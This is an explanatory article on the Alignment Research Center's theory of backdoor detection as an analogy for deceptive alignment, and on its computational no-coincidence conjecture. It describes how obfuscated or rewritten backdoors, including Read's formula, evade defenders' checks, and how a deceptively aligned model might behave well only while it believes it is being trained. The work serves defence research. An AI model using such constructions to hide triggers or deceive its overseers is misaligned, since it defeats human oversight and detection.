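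Kaneko makes a similar argument about trigger rules and tests it on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The main comparison used two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, adding poisoned examples made both the attack and a defender's attempts to reconstruct the rule more successful. When finding the key amounted to solving a problem related to learning with errors, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance, so the attacker could not use the data to teach the model a rule that was too hard for the defender to learn.

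The game is therefore more favourable to the defender when training can find the function. If a training procedure can learn f from examples, a defender can probably use the same procedure to relearn f from the suspect model's outputs, which is all the voting defence needs. But relearning is least trustworthy for deceptive alignment, because the new models may also be deceptive. A defence that avoids relearning has to examine how the network computes its outputs, and obfuscation makes that harder.

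The Alignment Research Center considers it rather unlikely that training would produce anything as precise as an obfuscated, punctured pseudorandom function. It thinks a trained network could much more plausibly be "punctured and obfuscated" in a looser sense, and notes that most networks remain largely opaque to people who try to reverse-engineer them. But an algorithm that looks for formal explanations might succeed where people fail, so this opacity is limited evidence that networks are obfuscated in this sense.

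Bogdanov and colleagues observe that, in cryptographers' experience, hardness of the strict kind nearly always results from careful design, and that small changes to an implementation can destroy it. But the random first layer of the networks they study is as hard to attack as lattice cryptography, although nobody designed it to be.

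## Defences that look at how the output was computed

Relearning a deceptive model may only produce more deceptive models, so Christiano and colleagues hope for mechanistic defences. These examine how the suspect function computed its output on the given input, instead of learning from samples of its behaviour. A simple example is the defence for special-cased functions, which reads the special input from the description.

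Deceptive alignment might be detectable because, intuitively, a model that behaves well only in training must work out whether it is in training. The part of the network that detects the end of training should be active on the trigger and inactive on most random inputs. A defender who recognised this activity would not need to know what an honest model would have answered. In *returning to arc*, Christiano suggests a similar use for explanations. Someone who understood why a model's predictions are accurate in training could also predict when they would stop being accurate, for example because the model tells the truth only when it believes that it is being trained.

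There are few examples of mechanistic defences, and the Alignment Research Center highlights whether they exist as an open question about the game. The best worked-out example is for decision trees.

### Flagging inputs that end in a deep leaf

A decision tree computes its output by testing input bits one at a time. The computation starts at the root, goes left if the tested bit is 0 and right if it is 1, and continues until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. The tree's size is its number of leaves. The depth of a leaf is the number of different bits tested on the path to it.

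Christiano and colleagues' defence runs the decision tree on the input, counts the bits it tests, and rejects the input if there are too many. They prove that this works for trees of polynomial size when the inputs are uniformly random (Theorem 6.1).

If a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender rejects every input that reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more, the rate of false alarms on random inputs is at most about 0.8 per cent. An input reaches a given leaf at depth k exactly when k particular bits have the right values, which is true of a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. Each leaf at depth 17 or more therefore receives at most one input in 131,072, and together these leaves receive at most 1000/2¹⁷ of all inputs.

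Suppose the trigger x* reaches a leaf of depth 16 or less in both the original tree f and the backdoored tree f*. The two paths together test at most 32 bits. Any input that matches x* on those bits follows the same two paths, so f and f* disagree on it as they do on x*. At least 2⁻³² of all inputs match, so the trees disagree on at least one input in about four billion.

If ε is smaller than that, the rules forbid such a pair of trees, so x* must reach a deep leaf of f or f*. The referee draws x* at random after the attacker has fixed f, so x* reaches a deep leaf of f with probability at most 0.8 per cent. Otherwise it reaches a deep leaf of f*, and the defender rejects. The defender therefore wins at least 99.2 per cent of rounds.

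For trees with s leaves and an acceptable failure probability δ, the general rule is to reject when

2^(−depth) ≤ δ/s,

and it works whenever ε < δ²/s².

The result is not trivial, because the attacker usually has legal moves in this game. They can pick an f with fewer leaves than the limit allows, find the shallow leaf that x* reaches, and replace it with a chain of tests that each compare one more bit of the input with x*. Each test adds only one leaf and halves the share of inputs affected. But a chain long enough to bring that share down to a small ε ends in a leaf deep enough for the defender to notice.

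### What the depth check costs and assumes

The check takes about as long as evaluating the tree once and uses no samples, whereas the voting defence used 400 million function values in the earlier example. No learner could be as fast, because a learner has to process examples.

Learning decision trees from random examples is also difficult. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, a 2025 overview, points out that an efficient method would first have to solve a simpler problem, learning functions that depend on only about log n of their n input bits. For n = 1,000, that means finding the right set of about ten bits, and there are more than 10²³ possible sets of ten. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) describes a method by Blanc and colleagues that runs in almost, but not quite, polynomial time on uniform inputs.

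If the learner may choose the inputs, the problem is easier and can be solved in polynomial time. A defender who holds the tree can evaluate it on any input, so a learning-based defence already works for decision trees under uniform inputs. Theorem 6.1 gives a much faster defence that works differently.

The depth check is faster than the voting defence, but it requires the attacker's change to be smaller. About 10,000 bits are enough to describe any tree with 1,000 leaves and 128 input bits, so the VC dimension of this class is at most about 10,000. The voting defence then fails at most 1 per cent of the time for ε up to about 7 × 10⁻⁸, while the depth check guarantees the same failure rate only for ε below 10⁻¹⁰.

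The proof also needs the input bits to be independent. If x₁ and x₂ are almost always equal, a tree that outputs x₁ almost never disagrees with a tree that outputs x₂, although each tests only one bit. A small ε therefore no longer forces either path to be long. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks would work for other functions that are constant on large regions, perhaps even with non-uniform inputs, but have not proved it.

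This defence depends less on the trigger being random than the voting defence does. The proof uses the randomness only to ensure that x* reaches a shallow leaf of f, so the check would still catch a backdoor whose x* was chosen deliberately, as long as the original tree handled x* by a short path. This is encouraging for deceptive alignment, where the trigger is not a random draw from the training inputs. However, the false-alarm rate is guaranteed only for random inputs. Harmless inputs of an unfamiliar kind might often reach deep leaves, and the defender would reject all those that did.

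### A backdoor that looks normal at every gate

In a decision tree, the depth of the leaf measures how unusual a computation is. Most programs have no such single measure. Boolean formulas are a natural next step. They consist of logic gates, like a circuit, but each gate's output feeds into only one other gate.

A defender could try to extend the depth check to formulas by looking at the pair of bits that enters each gate. Each pair has four possible patterns (00, 01, 10 and 11), and the defender could reject any input that produces a pattern very rare for its gate. A formula with 1,000 two-input gates has 4,000 patterns. If the defender rejects an input only when one of its patterns has a probability below one in 400,000, false alarms occur on at most 1 per cent of random inputs.

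Thomas Read found a backdoor that defeats this check. Write ab for "a and b", and a ∨ b for "a or b". With five variables, his two formulas are

f = x₅x₄

f* = (((x₁ ∨ x₅x₂)x₂ ∨ x₅x₃)x₃ ∨ x₅x₄)x₄.

To see what f* computes, multiply it out from the inside:

1. (x₁ ∨ x₅x₂)x₂ equals x₁x₂ ∨ x₅x₂.
2. Adding x₅x₃ and multiplying by x₃ gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₅x₂x₃ ∨ x₅x₃. The middle term is redundant, because x₅x₃ is 1 whenever it is, which leaves x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₅x₃.
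3. Adding x₅x₄ and multiplying by x₄ gives, in the same way, x₁x₂x₃x₄ ∨ x₅x₄.

The formula f* equals f with one extra term, x₁x₂x₃x₄. The extra term changes the output only when the first four variables are 1 and x₅ is 0, which is one input out of 32. With n variables, the same construction gives two formulas that differ on one input out of 2ⁿ.

Yet every gate in f* receives an ordinary pattern on this input. The formula has three stages, and each has three gates: one combines x₅ with the stage's own variable, an "or" gate adds the result to the value from the previous stage (or to x₁ in the first), and an "and" gate multiplies by the stage's variable again. The table gives the pattern that each gate receives on the trigger and how often a random input produces it:

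| Stage | First "and" gate | "Or" gate | Second "and" gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 01, probability 1/4 | 10, probability 3/8 | 11, probability 3/8 |
| x₃ | 01, probability 1/4 | 10, probability 1/4 | 11, probability 5/16 |
| x₄ | 01, probability 1/4 | 10, probability 3/16 | 11, probability 9/32 |

However many variables there are, every pattern at every gate has a probability of at least 1/8, so the check never raises an alarm.

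The trigger produces these common patterns in an unusual way. In the later stages, the value from the previous stage is usually 1 because x₅ and the previous variable are both 1. On the trigger, it is 1 because all the earlier variables are 1, but someone looking at a single gate sees the same bit in both cases.

Looking at two gates together is enough to catch this backdoor. In the last stage, the "or" gate receives 10 on 3/16 of inputs and the final "and" gate receives 11 on 9/32 of them, but both happen together only on the trigger. But a different formula might spread the evidence over more gates. Checking groups of some fixed size would be an efficient defence for all formulas if it were always enough, but nobody has shown that it is.

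*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, makes the same point about neural networks. No single neuron can be deceptively aligned, so a defender who analysed neurons one at a time would miss deception that arises from how they interact. The post suggests breaking a model into pieces that are simple and independent of each other, so that they cannot combine to produce a bad outcome. The gates in Read's formula are simple, but they share variables and are far from independent.

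### Rewriting the formula first

The multiplied-out version of f* exposes the backdoor. With 40 variables, it contains the product of the first 39, which equals 1 on only about one in 550 billion inputs. A defender who applied the gate check to this version would see the rare pattern on the trigger and reject.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that a mechanistic defence for formulas might therefore begin by rewriting them. Multiplying everything out can make a formula enormously longer, so it is not a general solution. For example, a product of 40 brackets of the form (a ∨ b), each with its own two variables, turns into 2⁴⁰ terms, or about a trillion. The defender would need a way to find a revealing version without trying every equivalent formula.

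Read's example hides the backdoor using the distributive law, without a secret key or cryptographic assumption. This takes 3(n − 2) gates where the original formula has one. Training seems more likely to produce a rearrangement like this than the obfuscated circuits that defeat every efficient defender. But such a simple method may also be easy to undo once the defender knows what to look for.

### Whether shallow circuits can be defended

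Formulas lie between decision trees, which are easy to defend, and general circuits, which are not if indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Any polynomial-size formula can be rewritten as a circuit of logarithmic depth, where the longest chain of gates from input to output grows only in proportion to log n, and any such circuit can be rewritten as a polynomial-size formula. Christiano and colleagues ask whether the class of these circuits is efficiently defendable under reasonable hardness assumptions (Question 7.1).

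Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that this class is not efficiently PAC learnable if discrete cube roots are hard to compute. Computing a discrete cube root means recovering x from the remainder when x³ is divided by N, where N is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone can make examples by choosing x, computing this remainder, and labelling it with one bit of x. A learner that could predict this bit for new remainders would reveal cube roots one bit at a time. Yet someone who knows the primes can build a shallow circuit that computes the bit, if the input also lists certain powers of the remainder.

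The question still appears to be open. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, describes finding a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable as a central theoretical challenge. AI systems have recently settled many open problems in theoretical computer science. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentions ten that an OpenAI model solved in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (2026), but he does not name this question among them.

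If the answer is yes, shallow circuits would be the natural class that AISI asks for, assuming cube roots are hard to compute. The defence would probably have to use the circuit's structure, since examples alone are not enough to predict the original function. It would also cover neural networks with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, because one can convert them into circuits of logarithmic depth. But a language model runs its network many times in sequence to write a long answer, so the whole computation can be much deeper than a single run.

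A negative answer would mean that an attacker can hide a trigger even in a computation with few sequential steps. The proof for general circuits does not show this, because the attacker's circuits would have to remain shallow after obfuscation. Private puncturing might allow a proof without an obfuscator, if shallow circuits can evaluate a suitable pseudorandom function. Even then, the result might not apply to networks with a fixed number of layers, since they may be less powerful than circuits of logarithmic depth.

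## Whether an explanation always exists

The key inside an obfuscated circuit and the secret vector of the random-features backdoor are short explanations that are hard to find. ARC also wants to explain networks that nobody designed, which may have no such key or vector. It still expects explanations of these networks to exist, because of a pattern in mathematics.

### Gowers's principle

Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, asks why mathematicians are so sure that π is a normal number, meaning that every string of digits appears in it as often as it would in a random sequence. Nobody has proved this, or even ruled out that the digits are all 0s and 1s from some point on. Gowers argues that any bias would need a reason, and that almost every reason he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits. Computers had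 produced 62.8 trillion digits by the time he wrote, with no sign of a pattern.

The argument relies on what he calls the no-coincidence principle, that any "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason. One of his examples is the number e^(π√163), which equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925 to fourteen decimal places. An arbitrary number has about one chance in a trillion of being so close to a whole number. But in number theory, this one can be written as a sum that starts with the whole number 640320³ + 744, and the remaining terms are all tiny.

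A reason in this sense does not have to be a proof. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of Chebyshev's bias: primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand informally why, but their proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's models proved one of these, the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, in November 2026, using 17.4 million lines of computer-checked code (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). This result alone may not be enough to establish the bias.

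### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC wanted a version of the principle precise enough to be true or false. Its computational no-coincidence conjecture, which Eric Neyman published for the group in 2025, is about reversible circuits. Every gate in such a circuit maps different inputs to different outputs, so the whole circuit permutes its possible inputs.

The circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits. A circuit C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, called the verifier, which takes a circuit C and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

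- For every circuit C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C that makes V accept.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

ARC suggests drawing a random circuit with n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three randomly chosen wires and is equally likely to be any of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

Property P plays the part of the outrageous coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, each of them would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The probability that none of them does is about

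(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, about a trillion inputs each have a one in a million chance of being a hit, so we would expect about a million hits. The probability of no hits is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. Fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits of this size fit ARC's description, so we would not expect even one to have P by chance.

Yet some circuits do have P. The simplest flips all 3n bits, which turns n zeros into n ones. More generally, P holds if every gate on one of the last n wires either always preserves or always flips that wire's bit, and the number of flips is odd. A random gate on a given wire does one or the other with probability 1/35. For n = 20, a random circuit contains such a wire with probability about 10⁻⁶¹⁷. This is far greater than the 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰ probability of P holding by chance, so a random circuit with P almost certainly has it because of some structure. The conjecture is stronger: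 every circuit with P has a structure that someone could describe briefly.

V does not have to prove that P holds. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ different inputs to the scrambled part now matter, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating P, so the circuit has P with probability about 1/e, or 37 per cent. Some of these circuits have P for no reason beyond the untouched bits, and V must accept them. The Alignment Research Center concludes that the untouched bits should be enough for V to accept a circuit, even though most such circuits lack P.

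### Simpler versions that did not work

ARC first considered circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and took "always outputs 1" as the surprising property. But this property is not surprising for many natural kinds of random circuit. For example, if a circuit has enough layers, random gates usually make it output the same bit for every input. V would also need no advice, because it could run the circuit on a few inputs and accept if every output was 1.

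ARC then tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. Sampling cannot confirm this property, because a circuit may output all zeros too rarely for any feasible number of trials to reveal it. But random circuits of this kind do not behave like random functions. Reversible circuits solve that problem, because each computes a permutation, which cannot give the same output for every input.

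The choice of gates matters too. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, so a circuit made only of Toffoli gates always maps all zeros to all zeros. No such circuit has P, so if only Toffoli gates were allowed, a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy the conjecture. ARC avoids this by allowing all 40,320 gates.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains in the discussion of its post that it tested the principle on triangles in graphs before it considered circuits. Each graph has three groups of n vertices, and any two vertices from different groups are connected with probability about 1/√n. For n = 10,000, a typical graph has about a million triangles, give or take roughly a thousand. ARC counted a graph as an outrageous coincidence if it had at least n^(1.75+ε) triangles for some fixed ε > 0, which is more than ten million when n = 10,000.

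The principle is true in this setting. V has to run in linear time, since with more time it could count the triangles. A graph can have this many triangles only if it has far too many edges or if the edges between two of the groups follow a strong pattern. The advice can describe that pattern by giving each vertex a weight, and V can check it in one pass through the edges. ARC found this uninteresting because the setting was too simple to allow many kinds of explanation. The same happened with larger polygons and with permanents, a matrix quantity that is very hard to compute. A quantity that is hard to compute may still be easy to explain when it is surprisingly large.

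### Why the verifier may make mistakes

If V had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers have such proofs. A single input is enough to prove that a circuit lacks P, if both the input and its output end in n zeros. But nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that a circuit has P.

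The Alignment Research Center shows that deciding whether a circuit has P is at least as hard as any problem in coNP. The reduction turns any circuit D with n input bits and one output bit into a reversible circuit that acts on three n-bit strings x, y and z. The reversible circuit flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0 and changes nothing if D(x) = 1. When z starts as all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the reversible circuit has P exactly when D never outputs 1. Short proofs of P would therefore give short proofs that a circuit never outputs 1, and hence short proofs for every problem in coNP.

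Like most complexity theorists, ARC's researchers believe that NP and coNP are different. They consider their own conjecture much more plausible than NP = coNP because V only has to detect that a circuit is not typical. In a very long random string of bits, for example, the share of zeros is almost certainly between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent. Similarly, V could accept any circuit with an unusual mix of gates without checking whether it has P, and would still reject nearly all random circuits.

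The 99 per cent figure is somewhat arbitrary. ARC suspects that any level below 100 per cent would work, if V may take longer as the level rises. A participant in the discussion later showed how to raise the figure under an extra assumption. If V accepts a circuit by mistake, the advice it accepted and an input that violates P together form a short proof of the mistake. Deciding whether a circuit fails P is as hard as any problem in NP, so an efficient translation can turn these wrongly accepted circuits into circuits without P, and all other circuits into circuits with P. A stricter verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and its translation.

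The stricter verifier still accepts every circuit with P, because the translation also has P. It corrects a mistake whenever V rejects the translation. If each round removes half of the mistakes, ten rounds reduce the error rate from 1 per cent to about 0.001 per cent. The extra assumption is that each round removes at least some fixed share of the mistakes. This assumption could fail if the translation usually turned one misleading circuit into another.

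The translations may also make the circuits much larger, so V's running time could grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Hilton finds the stronger version plausible if V is allowed that much time, so it does not make him much less confident in the original. If the running time grew much more slowly, V could have an error rate so low that it made no mistakes on any circuit of a given size, which would imply NP = coNP. Neyman doubts there is any easy way to show that the two statements are equivalent.

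The conjecture still appears to be open, and it may be very hard to settle. If NP = coNP, a perfect verifier exists and the conjecture is true, provided that ARC's property P is as rare as everyone expects. A disproof would therefore also show that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. P ≠ NP remains unproved, although in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this analogue as a warm-up for the main problem.

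ARC expects that if the conjecture is true, nobody can prove or disprove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, because there would be no way to rule out that some circuit has P purely by chance. It might still be possible to find a verifier that very probably works.

### Obfuscated circuits still have explanations

An obvious way to look for a counterexample is to take a circuit that has P for a simple reason and obfuscate it. The obfuscated circuit also has P, but the reason is no longer apparent from its gates. ARC's post does not discuss this case, and the answer that follows is not ARC's. It relies on little more than the definition of an obfuscator.

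Let π contain the original circuit, a short proof that this circuit has P, and the obfuscator's random bits. V checks the proof, then reruns the obfuscator with those bits to confirm that C computes the same function as the original. Both steps take polynomial time. π is also short enough, because an efficient obfuscator reads only polynomially many random bits.

V needs either a fixed, trusted obfuscator or a proof that the one used preserves the function. Otherwise π could specify a fake obfuscator that ignores its input and prints C, which would "explain" any circuit. Accepting an original circuit just because it looks unusual would also be risky. Anyone can make an ordinary circuit look unusual by adding pairs of gates that cancel out, which an obfuscator might then remove, so V could end up accepting almost everything.

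iO by itself therefore makes explanations hard to find, but does not stop them from existing. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, written by a former critic of ARC's agenda after a three-month work trial there, makes a related point about encryption. A circuit's surprising behaviour may have a good reason that nobody can guess without a secret code.

One proposed obfuscation method produces the kind of circuit that the conjecture is about. In *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing*, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues (2024) start with a reversible circuit and repeatedly make small random changes that preserve its function. They compare this to heating a material until it loses its original order. The mixed circuit has the same number of wires as the original. For the mixed circuit, π can be the original circuit, the proof that the original has P, and a list of the changes.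 If each change affects only a few wires, V can check it by trying every input to those wires, without trusting the obfuscator.

Without such a list, V would probably fail. Canetti and colleagues point out that no known feasible method can confirm that a given circuit computes even the identity, which returns every input unchanged. Disguised identity circuits should be easy to make, because each gate in Canetti and colleagues' construction is its own inverse. Any sequence of gates followed by the same gates in reverse order therefore computes the identity, and mixing can then hide the symmetry.

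Someone should also be able to disguise a circuit with P as a random one. They would build two long sequences of random gates, in which a gate can change one of the last n wires only if another of those wires carries a 1. A string that ends in n zeros keeps them through such a sequence, and no other string can acquire them. They would then put a NOT gate on one of the last n wires, between the two sequences. An input that ends in n zeros keeps them until the NOT gate turns one into a 1, and cannot regain them afterwards, so the circuit has P.

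Someone who only ran this circuit would probably mistake it for a random permutation, which also almost never returns n zeros in a feasible number of trials. If mixing hid the rule for choosing the gates, an efficient verifier without advice could not tell the circuit from a random one. It would have to accept both or reject both, and either choice would violate one of the conjecture's two conditions.

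Nobody has proved that mixing hides this much. Canetti and colleagues assume that moderately long pieces of a long random circuit look random even when the whole circuit must compute a fixed function. Their assumption builds on a 1996 conjecture, also by Gowers, about random reversible circuits. They acknowledge that there may be no efficient way to refute their assumption even if it is false.

The argument from rerunning the obfuscator covers only circuits that an efficient process made from a circuit with a known explanation. Someone with unlimited time could search through all circuits of a given size, test each one on every input and keep one that has P. The record of that search would be exponentially long, so it could not serve as π. ARC conjectures that even this circuit has a short explanation, but the only support for that is the expectation that P never happens by chance.

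### Doubts about the principle

According to ARC, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One participant in the discussion asked why a circuit chosen at random from all those with P should have a short explanation. Neyman replied that ARC had generated small circuits this way, and that the reason for P was obvious on inspection in each case. This is encouraging, but it would also be expected if simple structures are the most common cause of P, so it provides little evidence about rare circuits, for which the conjecture must also hold. Neyman agrees that larger circuits may behave differently.

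Another critic argued that the general principle is almost certainly false. Some mathematical patterns hold for a very long time before breaking, and some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. It would be a remarkable coincidence if no statement combined the two. ARC answered that a reason need not be a proof. The critic replied that any system of heuristic arguments will fail to explain some truths, just as Gödel showed that formal systems have true statements they cannot prove. On this view, most mathematical truths are arbitrary and can be justified only by checking them. For example, a small program might stop after exactly 15,000 steps, with no explanation shorter than running it.

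Hilton replies by comparing how surprising a fact is with how much information it takes to state it. Ten bits can pick out about 1,000 facts. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and these do not need a reason. ARC's principle applies only when a coincidence is much less likely than the length of its description would allow. Gowers instead limits his principle to sufficiently natural statements. Hilton's test is easier to make precise, and P passes it by a wide margin for large n.

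*Steelmanning heuristic arguments* comes around to the view that ARC has identified an interesting class of questions that combine logic with statistics, but still expects any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle to be false or unprovable. Suppose a circuit always outputs 0 because one part of it searches for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis, and there are none. A full explanation would have to include the fact that the hypothesis is true. Even if mathematicians had a proof millions of lines long, other statements of the same kind are true and have no proof. Checking every input would work for any single circuit, but it would usually take exponential time. Gödel's theorem shows why V could not simply be a proof checker, but it does not refute ARC's conjecture, since V can accept an argument that falls short of proof.

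A proof might refute the conjecture by showing that every possible verifier fails on some circuit, without identifying which one. Neyman accepts that a proof exhibiting the circuits could not refute it, because such a proof would have to show that an infinite family of circuits all have P, and V could then use it as the explanation for each of them.

### Versions for neural networks

The conjecture matters to ARC because a trained network is also surprising, in that it predicts its training data far better than a random network would. ARC says it might lose faith that networks can be explained and look for a new research direction if the conjecture were false. But a result about reversible circuits would not automatically carry over to neural networks.

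Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, look for random networks that could replace the random circuits. They need a network's outputs on different inputs to be nearly independent. For very wide networks with suitably scaled random weights, this depends on the activation function σ, which each unit applies to the sum of its inputs. The outputs become nearly independent with depth exactly when σ is nonlinear and its average value on normally distributed inputs is zero:

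E[σ(z)] = 0.

Tanh satisfies this condition, but ReLU does not, because its output is never negative. In a deep ReLU network, the outputs on different inputs become more and more alike, much as ARC's first random circuits tended to give the same output every time. Subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.4, from the ReLU's output solves the problem.

Dunbar and Aaronson then state a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and about log n layers. The surprising property is that no input of +1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. The conditions on V and π are the same as before. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether this version is true, and point out that the independence they have proved for networks is much weaker than what others have proved for reversible circuits.

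As stated, however, the property does not seem to be rare. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs were independent, about 37 per cent of networks would have none. V would have to accept all of these, so it could not reject 99 per cent of random networks. A simple repair is to look at only half of the outputs. Each input then has a 2^(−n/2) chance of making them all negative, and the probability that no input does so falls to about e^(−2^(n/2)).

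A participant in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) discussion sketched a version closer to ARC's aim. It involves a transformer and a random source of text that is easier to predict than uniformly random characters. The surprising property is that the transformer predicts the text well on average. V must accept every transformer with this property when given suitable advice, and must reject 99 per cent of transformers whatever the advice.

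The participant argued that V could not succeed by testing the transformer on a few texts, because a transformer that predicts well on average can still do badly on those texts. But sampling is a good way to estimate averages, so with enough pseudorandom samples V could probably tell good predictors from bad ones without any advice. The same problem ruined the first formulation by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A conjecture about average performance would be relevant to explanations only if it prevented V from relying on samples. The matching sampling principle, now central to ARC's work, does this by requiring a mechanistic estimate.

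## Finding the explanation while the model is trained

The builder of an obfuscated circuit has a short explanation of it that nobody else can efficiently recover. ARC's main way around the hardness results is to put its explainer in the builder's position by running it during training instead of starting from the finished weights.

### What the key gives a defender

In the attack that defeats every efficient defender, the attacker punctures the key K of an obfuscated pseudorandom function F_K at the trigger x* and stores the opposite of the correct output there. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender who had the unpunctured key could easily detect the trigger. Given a circuit f′ and an input x′, this defender can proceed as follows:

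1. Run the circuit to get f′(x′).
2. Use the key to compute F_K(x′).
3. Accept if the two bits match, and reject if they differ.

On heads, the circuit computes F_K on every input, so the two bits match. On tails, the input is x* and the circuit returns 1 − F_K(x*), so the bits differ. The defender therefore wins every round without looking inside the obfuscated code. With 128-bit inputs, knowing the 128 bits of K raises the defender's chance of winning from about one half to certainty.

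The backdoored circuit does not contain K, because the attacker replaced it with the punctured key. But the attacker needed K to do this, so a record of the construction would include K.

### Changing the rules of the game

In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center suggests four ways to change the backdoor detection game:

- The original function must be one that a learner obtained from a dataset.
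- The attacker may choose the trigger, but it must satisfy a formal condition that is expensive to check.
- The attacker has a limited computing budget.
- The defender can see the attacker's computation.

The first change would rule out the obfuscation attack in its current form, because ordinary training cannot learn a pseudorandom function from examples. If the attacker could also alter part of the dataset, the game would become data poisoning. Letting the attacker choose the trigger would bring the game closer to deceptive alignment, where the trigger is not drawn at random from the training inputs. A computing budget would help only if it were quite tight, because the obfuscation attack runs in polynomial time.

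Showing the defender the attacker's computation is the change most relevant to ARC's plan, because it corresponds to observing the training process. It makes the obfuscation attack useless, since the defender would see the attacker choose K. But if the defender also saw the attacker add an exception for x*, they could read off the answer. Real training has no step labelled as the insertion of a backdoor, so a realistic version of the game would have to make the defender work out what each step did.

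### Searching for the model and its explanation together

In the Alignment Research Center (ARC) post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), Christiano argued that it might be possible to find an explanation for a model's behavior while training the model. His argument assumes that ARC can define explanations formally and measure how good they are. Finding one is then a search problem much like training, with an objective that a computer can evaluate.

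He first supposes that explanations are no larger than models. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, has 175 billion parameters, so one might hope to explain a simple behaviour, such as the correlation between "happy" and "smile" in its output, with at most that many. How this assumption helps depends on how the search for the model works.

Finding a model that takes b bits to describe by exhaustive search takes up to 2ᵇ attempts. Searching the same way for an explanation of at most b bits takes no more attempts, so anyone with enough compute to find the model could also find the explanation.

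This holds even for obfuscated circuits. Finding a particular million-bit circuit by exhaustive search could take 2^1,000,000 attempts, while trying every 128-bit key takes only 2^128. The obfuscation theorem applies to defenders who have far less time than either search would need. Obfuscation is a problem because an attacker who knows the key can build the circuit directly, with little computation.

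Training could also work by local search, which makes small random changes to the model and keeps those that reduce its error. The argument then has to hold at every step. Suppose the explainer has a good explanation of the current model, and the next improvement takes about a million attempts to find, roughly the number needed to guess 20 bits correctly. If changing 20 bits of the explanation is enough to update it, the explainer can also find that change in about a million attempts.

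Real training uses gradient descent, which calculates what small changes to the weights will reduce the error instead of trying changes at random. Christiano says gradient descent is more complicated to analyse than local search, but he thinks it very plausible that a method that works for local search can be extended to it.

The assumption about local search is easy to doubt, because a small change to a program can make its behaviour depend on a very deep fact. For example, adding a short search for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis makes a program's output depend on whether the hypothesis is true.

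The Alignment Research Center (ARC) can reply that an explanation may be much shorter than a proof. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, among the whole numbers up to N, the count with an even number of prime factors and the count with an odd number differ by at most roughly √N. We would expect this if a coin toss decided which group each number belonged to. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* uses this assumption to estimate the difference for numbers below 2³⁰. The assumption takes one sentence to state, but it could be wrong, and an estimator that relied on it would then need further advice.

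### When the explanation is larger than the rules

Christiano himself rejects the assumption that explanations are always smaller than models. His counterexample is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules can be written in about 200 bits, but explaining a particular correlation might require describing a pattern of 250 cells. An explanation can be arbitrarily larger than the rules.

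In ARC's thought experiment, two sensors in the Game of Life, A and B, lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. B often detects a live cell 100 steps after A does. The cause is a glider, a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Gliders aren't part of the rules, so an explainer that only followed how a model learned the rules might never find them.

But an explainer can find gliders by running the rules. If each cell has a 10 per cent chance of starting alive, a given 3 × 3 block forms one particular version of the glider with probability 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or about one in 150,000. A random grid of a million cells therefore contains six or seven on average. If the explainer examines as many random cells as the model simulates, it finds gliders about as quickly as they appear in the model. A pattern too rare for this search to find would usually also be too rare to cause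 a noticeable correlation.

Christiano therefore conjectures that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. He calls this plausible and says ARC had found no clear counterexamples, but he also says he has no strong argument that it holds in the worst case.

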